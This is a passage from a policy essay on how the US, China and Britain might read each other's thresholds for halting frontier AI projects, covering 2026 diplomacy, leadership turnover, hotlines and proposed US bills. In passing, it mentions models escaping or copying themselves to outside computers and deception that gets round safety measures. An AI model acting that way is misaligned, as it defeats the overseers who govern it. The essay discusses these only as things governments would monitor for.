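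The two readings can contradict each other, and the observing state's own decision rule then determines which one it acts on. After Iraq and Iran, it would be reasonable to expect it to act on the leader's reading. But all three of Yarhi-Milo's cases involve democracies judging authoritarian states, and Chinese leaders may not read Washington in the same way.

### Can open opposition make a state easier to read?

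Kenneth Schultz argued in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998) that public disagreement within a state can help foreign governments judge its threats. A government has an incentive to bluff about its willingness to fight. An opposition party that wants to win the next election has little reason to go along with a bluff, since it gains if the policy fails. When it supports a threat, foreign governments have a second, more believable source, and when it objects, they learn that the threat may be empty. In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, leading British Liberals backed the Conservative government's demand that French troops leave a fort on the Nile, and France withdrew.

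Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenge the general claim in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), which found that threats by democracies had been no more successful than threats by other states. Schultz's mechanism could still work in particular cases, and it would be useful if it worked for AI.

An opposition's endorsement of its government's claim is informative to foreigners only if the opposition knows something they don't. Suppose a government announces that its leading model is under control, and a rival state gives this a 50 per cent chance of being true. If opposition politicians had seen the test results, they might endorse a true statement 90 per cent of the time and a false one 20 per cent of the time. Their endorsement would then raise the rival's estimate to 82 per cent. If they had seen nothing, they would be equally likely to endorse a true statement or a false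 one, so their endorsement would leave the estimate at 50 per cent. If there were a one in five chance that they had seen the results, and they otherwise decided by a coin toss, their endorsement would raise the estimate only to 57 per cent.

American legislators mostly have not seen the evidence on whether a model is safe. The companies hold it, they redacted much of what METR found, and the government keeps its own tests secret. So when Congress argues about a model's safety, Beijing will learn more about American politics than about the model.

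Company employees are a better match for the opposition in Schultz's argument, because they have seen the evidence and risk their jobs by contradicting their employer. Competing developers are also a better match, because they can judge from their own work whether a rival's alarm is plausible. If Anthropic and OpenAI agree that something is dangerous, a foreign analyst should give that more weight than agreement between two political parties, although the companies might also agree because they both want the same regulation.

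Schultz's argument works much better when the dispute is about what the country will accept. Legislators know whether they would vote for a law that halts training, or oppose a president who attacked a Chinese data centre. If the opposition publicly promised to support a halt, Beijing could reasonably consider one more likely. China has no opposition party that could make a similar promise in return.

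### "We can't pause"

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." By then his government had forced two Anthropic models offline, asked OpenAI to limit one of its models, and begun approving the lists of partners who could use the most sensitive models.

Bessent's remarks and the American restrictions were probably not parts of a single plan. Bessent was talking about halting development, while the restrictions covered release and came mostly from a fear of hackers. The Commerce Department, not the Treasury, had signed the most drastic of them. But a Chinese official making the mistake Jervis describes could conclude that Washington was keeping the best models for itself and using China as an excuse to continue training them.

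The remark also reveals very little about how dangerous Bessent thinks AI is, because his stated reason was about China. Either a government that would pause if China did or one that would never pause could have made the same remark. The Center for American Progress notes both possibilities. The first matters most for the racing model described earlier.

Around the same time, a post by China Central Television, the state broadcaster, set out two principles for talks. The first was to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that Washington should show that any rules bind its own companies before it asks China to restrict anything. The post singled out Anthropic and called for investigations of American companies and third-party audits. Observers widely took it as a list of Beijing's conditions, but it's unclear which part of the Chinese state wanted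 it published.

The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has mostly met the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The administration's voluntary framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American models face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do. This is a fair point, but the administration hasn't published the framework, so Beijing can't check the restraint and is unlikely to give the administration credit for it.

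### What the talks produced

Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September for talks that one report had said would not cover AI. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to meet again and that Bessent gave no further details. China's commerce ministry described the session as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in 2024, without significant results.

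Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) covers China's account, which says the two countries can continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The two countries agreed to hold another exchange by November and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

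The American and Chinese governments did not agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the American one uses "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents" where the Chinese one uses "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The difference probably only reflects Trump's taste, but taken literally, the American version could leave out an accident with an ordinary AI system that the Chinese version includes.

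On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes much the same split between them as in September.

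The main result Bessent announced from Shenzhen concerned weapons. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the same interview, he describes the agreement as covering only a "major military operation". An AI system that picks targets for a single drone would fall under the first wording but perhaps not the second. Neither wording covers a company losing control of a model in its own data centre.

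Each government hears about the other's AI policy mainly from negotiators who would have to ask a colleague before they could stop anything. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes a senior American official calling Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, "the point guys on China". Neither of them runs the American restrictions on AI models. He Lifeng is an economic official, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates releases in China. Bessent and Lutnick had also differed over chip exports. After Shenzhen, Bessent played this down by saying that everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions, but a cabinet member would say that whether or not it was true.

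### Hotlines, definitions and tests

The Center for American Progress had made five proposals before the September talks. By 21 November the two governments had announced one of them and parts of two others.

| Proposal | What the governments announced |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent safety concerns | A channel for serious incidents |
| A shared definition of a genuine security threat | Nothing |
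| A regular working group on slowing frontier AI | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with no stated aim of slowing anything |
| Open publication of research on alignment and control | Nothing |
| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | Separate texts on the dialogue and the channel |

The channel is worth having, because a quick message from Washington might stop Beijing from mistaking an escaped model for an attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained what kind of incident would justify using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The channel is also of little use if the other side doesn't answer, as when China's defence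 minister declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The channel also carries news of an incident after it happens, but a rival needs to know the threshold beforehand. It would be more useful if each side named an official who could explain in advance who can halt a project and who can block a halt. In the example, a rival convinced that the safety team could not halt the project alone would cut its uncertainty from 11 points to 2.4 without learning anything new about what the five actors believe.

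A shared definition of an AI threat would take longer to negotiate than the 2024 statement on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser during the talks, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement took more than a year. Hardly anyone would argue against human control of nuclear weapons, and loss of control of AI is much harder to define.

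The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that governments are converging on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't reliably predict or control. It calls the fourth the most debated and the hardest to define. It suggests a common list of serious incidents to be reported within about 72 hours, including stolen models, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and deception that gets round safety measures. Such a list is easier to agree on than a definition, because officials only have to recognise an event. But it would also include "behaviors outside intended limits", and engineers who applied that literally would report more incidents than any hotline could handle.

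Several governments also use computing power to decide which models need closer scrutiny. GCSP proposes a band of roughly $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ calculations in training, together with evidence of unusual capability. A number like this appeals to negotiators because both sides can understand it the same way. But it only identifies which models officials should worry about, so two governments could use the same number and halt at completely different test results.

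Joint testing would address the question more directly. If American and Chinese officials saw the same results at the same time, each side would at least know what the other was reacting to. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, where Chinese officials could ask questions. It also quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks that honestly showing what Americans are observing would be "a huge way to influence China". The briefing seems a good first step because the incident is already public and no one would need to hand over a dangerous model.

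Later steps would be harder. Sullivan notes that inspectors can count missiles and warheads but can't easily determine everything an algorithm can do. A detailed test of hacking skills might also teach the other side how to hack. Officials who agree on a result may still disagree about what to do, as Anthropic and METR nearly did over a much narrower question.

### The case for ambiguity

Published criteria would give a rival the most information. A government could announce, for example, that it would halt any model that had copied itself to outside computers without permission. The usual objection is that publishing a threshold encourages a rival to go right up to it.

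Suppose a state would attack a foreign project at 70. If it publishes that number and the rival believes it, the rival can safely go to 69. If the state keeps the number secret, suppose the rival's estimate follows a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. A rival that accepts only a 5 per cent chance of an attack has to stop at about 54, which is 15 points lower than if it had known the threshold. But a rival willing to accept a 60 per cent chance will go to about 72.5, past the threshold it would have respected if it had known it. So ambiguity works well against cautious rivals but badly against those willing to take large risks. It also works badly against a rival that is confidently wrong, as Jervis would lead one to expect.

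Another weakness of a published line is that outsiders may not know who in a divided state will have a say in enforcing it. In August 2012 President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. Obama said he had decided to strike, but he asked Congress for approval first. The line was well known, but people hadn't known that Congress would get a say. Approval looked unlikely, and Obama then accepted a Russian proposal to remove Syria's chemical weapons instead.

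Secrecy about a threshold is most useful when crossing it would trigger an attack, because a rival that knows the threshold can exploit it. A state that publishes the level at which it would halt its own work also takes a risk, since a competitor then knows when it will have a chance to catch up. But if each side is willing to pause as long as the other does, keeping these levels secret could cause the race both want to avoid. They could exchange the levels privately, although a private promise is easier to abandon.

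The case for secrecy is much weaker for limits on release. A rival gains little from knowing when American customers will lose access to a model. Some details of the tests should stay secret because they could help hackers and because developers might train their models to score just below the line. But the government could publish who decides, which kinds of danger count and roughly what happens next. The framework the Trump administration finished in August covers access to models before release, so the administration is keeping secret the criteria it could most safely publish.

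## Allowing for changes of leadership and government

A state's threshold can change because its officials learn something new about AI or because new officials replace them. A new official can change the threshold suddenly even if the technology stays the same, and an analyst who watches only test results will miss that change.

### One new leader, four results

Suppose the political leader in the five-actor example, who would halt the project at 75, loses an election to someone who would halt it at 60. The other four actors stay in their posts and don't change their minds.

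| Decision rule | Old threshold | New threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one actor can halt | 50 | 50 | None |
| A majority decides | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| The political leader decides | 75 | 60 | −15 |
| All must agree to halt | 80 | 80 | None |

The new leader is ready to stop the project before the intelligence agency is. Under majority rule, the project now stops at 65, when the agency's vote completes the majority. If all must agree, it still runs until 80, when the chief executive agrees to stop.

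A less public appointment can matter more than an election. If all the actors must agree to halt and the company replaces its chief executive with someone who would halt at 60, the state's threshold falls from 80 to 75, because the old leader is then the last to agree. If any one actor can halt and the safety team gets a new head who would wait until 85, the threshold rises from 50 to 65.

New leaders also choose new officials, as Krasner pointed out about American presidents. If the leader at 60 appoints an intelligence chief who would halt at 58 and a military planner who would halt at 62, the majority threshold falls to 60, twice as far as the election alone would have moved it.

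### How quickly a list of names goes out of date

If each of $n$ posts has a yearly chance $h$ of changing hands, and the changes are independent, the chance that at least one has changed after $t$ years is

$$P=1-(1-h)^{nt}.$$

If each of three key posts has a 30 per cent chance of changing hands in a year, the chance that at least one has changed hands is 66 per cent after one year and 88 per cent after two. It passes 50 per cent after about eight months, so interviews from last winter are probably out of date for at least one post.

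But changes of personnel tend to happen at the same time. If one reshuffle always replaced all three people, the yearly chance of any change would be only 30 per cent, though the analyst would lose all three estimates at once. On average, 0.9 posts change hands each year in both cases.

Turnover also varies widely between posts. Xi has led China since 2012, while Li Shangfu lasted about seven months as his defence minister in 2023. Chris Fall, director of the American testing centre, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation. For posts like Fall's, estimating the likely successor's threshold in advance is worthwhile.

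### The revoked order and the renamed testers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) records. He did so on his first day in office, when models were no safer than they had been the day before. The Republican platform had promised the repeal months earlier, so a foreign analyst could have predicted it without knowing anything about AI.

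The revocation removed a source of evidence that a later decision might have relied on. It didn't directly change the level at which the United States would halt a project, because Biden's order set no such level.

The Commerce Department's testing centre began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and narrowed its aims. It has since become CAISSI. Because the centre's instructions have changed at least once in three years, an analyst who compares its reports over time should check whether different results reflect changes in the models or only in the questions the centre asked.

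Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, but the institute kept testing whether models could copy themselves. A new name therefore doesn't prove that testers have stopped looking for loss of control.

### From Wiles to Miller

On 6 November 2026, three days after the midterm elections, Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace Susie Wiles as chief of staff. The change seems to have been unrelated to AI. Barmann (2026), in *Susie Wiles, First-Ever Female Chief of Staff at the White House*, relays reports that Wiles took the blame for about $400 million of fruitless election spending.

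The change still mattered for AI. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the previous eight months, coordinating the many departments involved. Axios had reported in June that she was not usually involved in day-to-day AI policy. Both accounts could be true if she settled disputes between departments without following the details, or if her role grew over the summer. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the June order also gave the chief of staff a role in designating which models the government reviews early. That role presumably passed to Miller.

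Miller soon began replacing other people. Political Wire's *Inside Stephen Miller's First Week as Trump's Chief of Staff* (2026) quotes CNN's report that he was consolidating control and planned to overhaul procedures and personnel. On 19 November the White House confirmed that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was leaving after a series of technology outages. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reports that Miller had pushed for the departure because he thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026) also cites sources who called it amicable. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over temporarily.

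Within two weeks, two of the officials who help designate models had changed. Cairncross had also been one of Bessent's main opponents on AI, so his departure may have strengthened the Treasury.

None of this shows how dangerous Miller thinks AI is. Pantazi, Caputo and Walker (2026) note in *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* that he favours a harder line on Iran and immigration. His views on Iran might bear on whether he would advise attacking a foreign AI project, but they don't indicate when he would want to halt an American one.

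The reported "void" could have lowered or raised the threshold. Without a coordinator, the Commerce Department might act before anyone could object, or two departments might argue while a dangerous model kept running. Routine work continued, since the president's AI task force agreed on deadlines with six companies on 3 December. An analyst should therefore widen the estimated range for the United States and leave its midpoint unchanged until Miller has handled a case.

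### Britain under Starmer and under Burnham

Keir Starmer's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. His government never passed them. In early 2025 it published a plan to spread the use of AI through the economy, and it joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris.

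Andy Burnham, also of Labour, succeeded Starmer in the summer of 2026 and took a different tone. In September, as Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported, he said that governments should take the biggest decisions about AI and not leave them to technology companies. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world might be near a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept:

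- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20.

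The two men differ less in policy than in tone. Kanishka Narayan has served as AI minister under both, and neither has passed a law on frontier models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government wants an international agreement before it legislates at home. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) adds that Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months.

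Burnham's tipping point is closer to a capability level than anything Trump or Xi has said in public. But he didn't say what Britain would do if a company reached it, so the speech is a better guide to what Britain will argue for at the G20 than to Britain's own threshold.

### Five days at OpenAI

Companies change leaders too. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The first interim replacement lasted a weekend. The next was Emmett Shear, who had written two months earlier that he favoured slowing AI development to a small fraction of its speed at the time. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back, and it agreed within five days of dismissing him.

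If Shear had stayed and acted on his stated views, OpenAI would have had a much more cautious chief executive without running any new tests. The episode also showed that the board's legal power to replace the chief executive depended on staff being willing to stay.

When Altman returned as chief executive, most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, so different people could now overrule him. An analyst who recorded only his return would have missed this change.

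### New people and new minds

When a threshold moves, the analyst needs to know how much of the movement came from the new person and how much from new evidence. Let $t(p,e)$ be the threshold of person $p$ after seeing evidence $e$. The total change is then

$$\underbrace{t(\text{new},\text{old evidence})-t(\text{old},\text{old evidence})}_{\text{change of person}}+\underbrace{t(\text{new},\text{new evidence})-t(\text{new},\text{old evidence})}_{\text{change of mind}}.$$

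Suppose a leader with a danger threshold of 75 is replaced by one with a threshold of 60, and a warning from the government's testers then lowers the new leader's threshold to 52. The change of leader accounts for 15 points of the 23-point fall, and the warning accounts for the other 8. The next election could reverse the 15-point fall at once, but the 8-point fall is more likely to last because the next leader will probably read the same warning.

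Burnham's speech looks largely like a change of mind. He was prime minister in both September and November, so a change of leader can't explain why his language became much more urgent between them. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by the MP who questioned him, Burnham attributes "a change in our posture" to recent conversations with AI companies and a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

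Starmer might have made a similar speech if he had received that letter, but nobody can know. The institute published striking results on self-copying while he was in office, and he apparently gave no comparable warning. Burnham may be more receptive to his testers, in which case he responded to the evidence only because of who he is.

The American case is clearer because policy changed under the same president. The administration that revoked Biden's order was vetting models by mid-2026. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

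Sacks had left the White House by then, and his ally Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave in June. But Sacks still got the May order postponed, so his departure doesn't explain much. Trump, Bessent and Lutnick were in office throughout, and Mythos changed what they were willing to do about hackers.

It doesn't seem to have changed Trump's mind about loss of control. In September he claimed that he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). If he is right, that protection will last only until he leaves office, by January 2029 at the latest.

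### What rivals should infer from a new leader

Political scientists have studied how foreign governments respond to a change of leader, mostly in trade and military disputes. Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith argue in *Punishing the Prince* (2008) that states can make cooperation depend on who leads the other state. If a leader breaks an agreement, the other side stops cooperating until that leader is replaced. Voters who want the cooperation back then have a reason to remove the leader, so leaders who are easy to remove are more careful to keep their word. McGillivray and Smith therefore expect a change of leader to disturb relations more in autocracies than in democracies, and their evidence from trade supports this.

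Applied to AI, their argument implies that Beijing could hold Trump to a promise to pause by threatening to end cooperation for as long as he is in office. The threat is weaker than it would be against a first-term president, because Trump can't stand again, so voters can't punish him. A similar threat against Xi would rely on his colleagues, who have never shown that they could remove him.

Scott Wolford's *The Turnover Trap* (2007) uses a formal model to explain why new leaders may get into more conflicts. Their rivals don't yet know how determined they are. New leaders also expect many more disputes, so they have much to gain from a reputation for toughness, and even those who would prefer to give way have a reason to stand firm. This incentive weakens as leaders build a record and have fewer disputes ahead of them.

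In *Reputation for Resolve* (2020), Danielle Lupton found that what leaders say and do early in office strongly shapes how others see them, and that these impressions are hard to change. Lupton used survey experiments and Cold War cases, including Nikita Khrushchev's dealings with Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy.

All three works treat a reputation as belonging to the leader as well as the country, but their implications for a rival conflict. If Wolford is right, early toughness is poor evidence, because even irresolute leaders have a reason to display it. Lupton's findings suggest that rivals rely on early behaviour anyway and then interpret later events to fit. Wolford and Lupton can both be right if rivals predictably make the mistake of forming a firm opinion when the leader has most reason to mislead them.

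A rival that treats a new leader's dismissive first-year speech like a third-year speech could be much too confident that the leader has a high AI danger threshold. Suppose a new leader is equally likely to have a high or a low threshold. Leaders with high thresholds always dismiss the danger in public, and in their first year 60 per cent of those with low thresholds do the same so as not to look weak. A dismissive speech then raises the probability of a high threshold from 50 to only 62.5 per cent. If the share who pretend falls to 20 per cent by the third year, the same speech raises it from 50 to 83 per cent.

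It isn't obvious what toughness means here, though. A leader can look tough towards a rival by racing ahead or threatening to sabotage its project. But a leader who halts a domestic project may look tough to voters and weak to generals. None of these three works covers the decision to halt a project, so they are more useful for predicting attacks than halts.

McGillivray and Smith's expectation about democracies also fits trade better than AI policy, because companies, contracts and laws keep trade going when a president leaves. American AI policy has depended much more on what the sitting president will tolerate, and a new president cancelled the main federal rules in a day.

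A change of leader can end a mutual pause even if the new leader is just as cautious as the old one. In the racing model described at the start, each of the two states pauses only if it expects the other to pause. If one state gets a new leader and the other is no longer sure that state will pause, both may start racing again. A new leader who intends to keep a pause should therefore tell the other side before taking office or immediately afterwards, and prove it by doing something that a leader planning to race would be unwilling to do.

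### What holds a threshold in place

An executive order is the easiest commitment to undo. Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months, and Trump could withdraw his own June 2026 order with a signature.

A statute is harder to repeal, because in the United States the House, the Senate and usually the president have to agree, but the president can still decline to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump then repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it while he looked for a buyer. A foreign analyst who had read only the law and the judgment would have expected the app to be banned.

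A new leader can abandon an international agreement, although doing so gives rivals a reason to complain. In May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which his predecessor's government had negotiated, even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. The deal was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved as a treaty, but Senate approval might not have saved it. The following year, Trump also withdrew from a Senate-approved missile treaty with Russia, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

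Career staff can preserve evidence from one government to the next. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded Britain's AI institute in 2023, and it has since worked for two Labour prime ministers. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute when he quoted its letter. The institute's staff had no power to set Burnham's threshold, but they could show him how their results had changed over three years. But new governments can dismiss staff or stop listening to them, as the American testers' experience shows.

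Company policies are probably the weakest of these commitments. Anthropic has revised its safety policy repeatedly since February 2026 without needing outside approval. The founders' control of Anthropic may do more than the policy to keep its threshold steady, which is reassuring only if their judgment is good.

### Three bills to block a model

Three proposals in Congress would put more of this into law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws. They differ in how the government would use its power.

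| Proposal | Form in early December 2026 | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A bill from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

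The MONITOR Act would reverse the default for releases, keeping a model off the market while the regulator is undecided, whereas a regulator with only the power to block lets a model through until it acts. The SAFE AI Act would probably matter most for loss of control, because evaluators inside a company could see a model before release, and a limit on the growth of capabilities could affect training. It would also make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others, which would give executives their own reason to stop sooner.

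All three place the regulator in a department whose secretary the president can dismiss, so they would reduce the president's influence without removing it. In the earlier worked example for the United States, the threshold for restricting a model was 60 under a president who tolerated Commerce's restrictions and 75 under one who mostly didn't. If a law let the regulator block a model whatever the president thought, the threshold would be 60 under both. But the less tolerant president could replace the regulator with someone who would wait until 78, and the developer would then again act first, at 75.

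### What the new Congress could change

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects an appetite for heavy regulation but points out that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. Londono welcomes this constraint, writing for the Cato Institute, which usually opposes regulation. Regardless of that preference, Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both houses required to override a veto. A compromise attached to a bill that Trump wants, such as the annual defence authorisation, is more likely than an override.

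Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in the new Congress's first month, most of its measures would not start until July 2028, 18 months later and six months before the next president takes office. A rival should therefore judge the bill partly by who might win the 2028 presidential election.

Congress can act sooner without passing a new regulatory law. The Senate must approve a permanent national cyber director, so from January Democrats can reject a nominee whose views on AI they dislike. They can also press for a larger budget for the testing centre. Committees can summon executives and demand documents. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale says it expects AI hearings and subpoenas.

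Subpoenas could also help foreign governments. If committee members had read the companies' unredacted test results, Beijing would learn more than it does now from whether they publicly agreed with the administration.

### Lines that go out of date

The usual objection to writing a threshold into law is that AI changes faster than legislation. Biden's reporting line of $10^{26}$ calculations is a good example. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, by December 2026 a developer could match a model that sat exactly on Biden's line in October 2023 with about $4\times10^{24}$ calculations, 25 times fewer. A law that set the line at $10^{26}$ would not require the developer to report the new model, even though it would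 perform as well as the one that worried the law's drafters.

A line based on what a model can do would also go out of date, though more slowly. Better methods of supervision might make a capability safe in 2030 that was dangerous in 2026, and new tests might show that the danger had always started at a lower level of capability. If the line drifts by 5 points a year from the level that well-informed officials would choose, the error after three years is 15 points, the same as from replacing the leader at 75 with one at 60.

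The objection is a good reason to review the number often, but not to leave everything to the president. Legislators can let a regulator set the number and write into the law who decides, what happens if nobody does, and how soon the number must be reviewed. The European Union's AI Act works roughly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes $10^{25}$ calculations, and it lets the European Commission update that figure without rewriting the law. However, a future Commission that worried less about AI could use the same power to raise the threshold.
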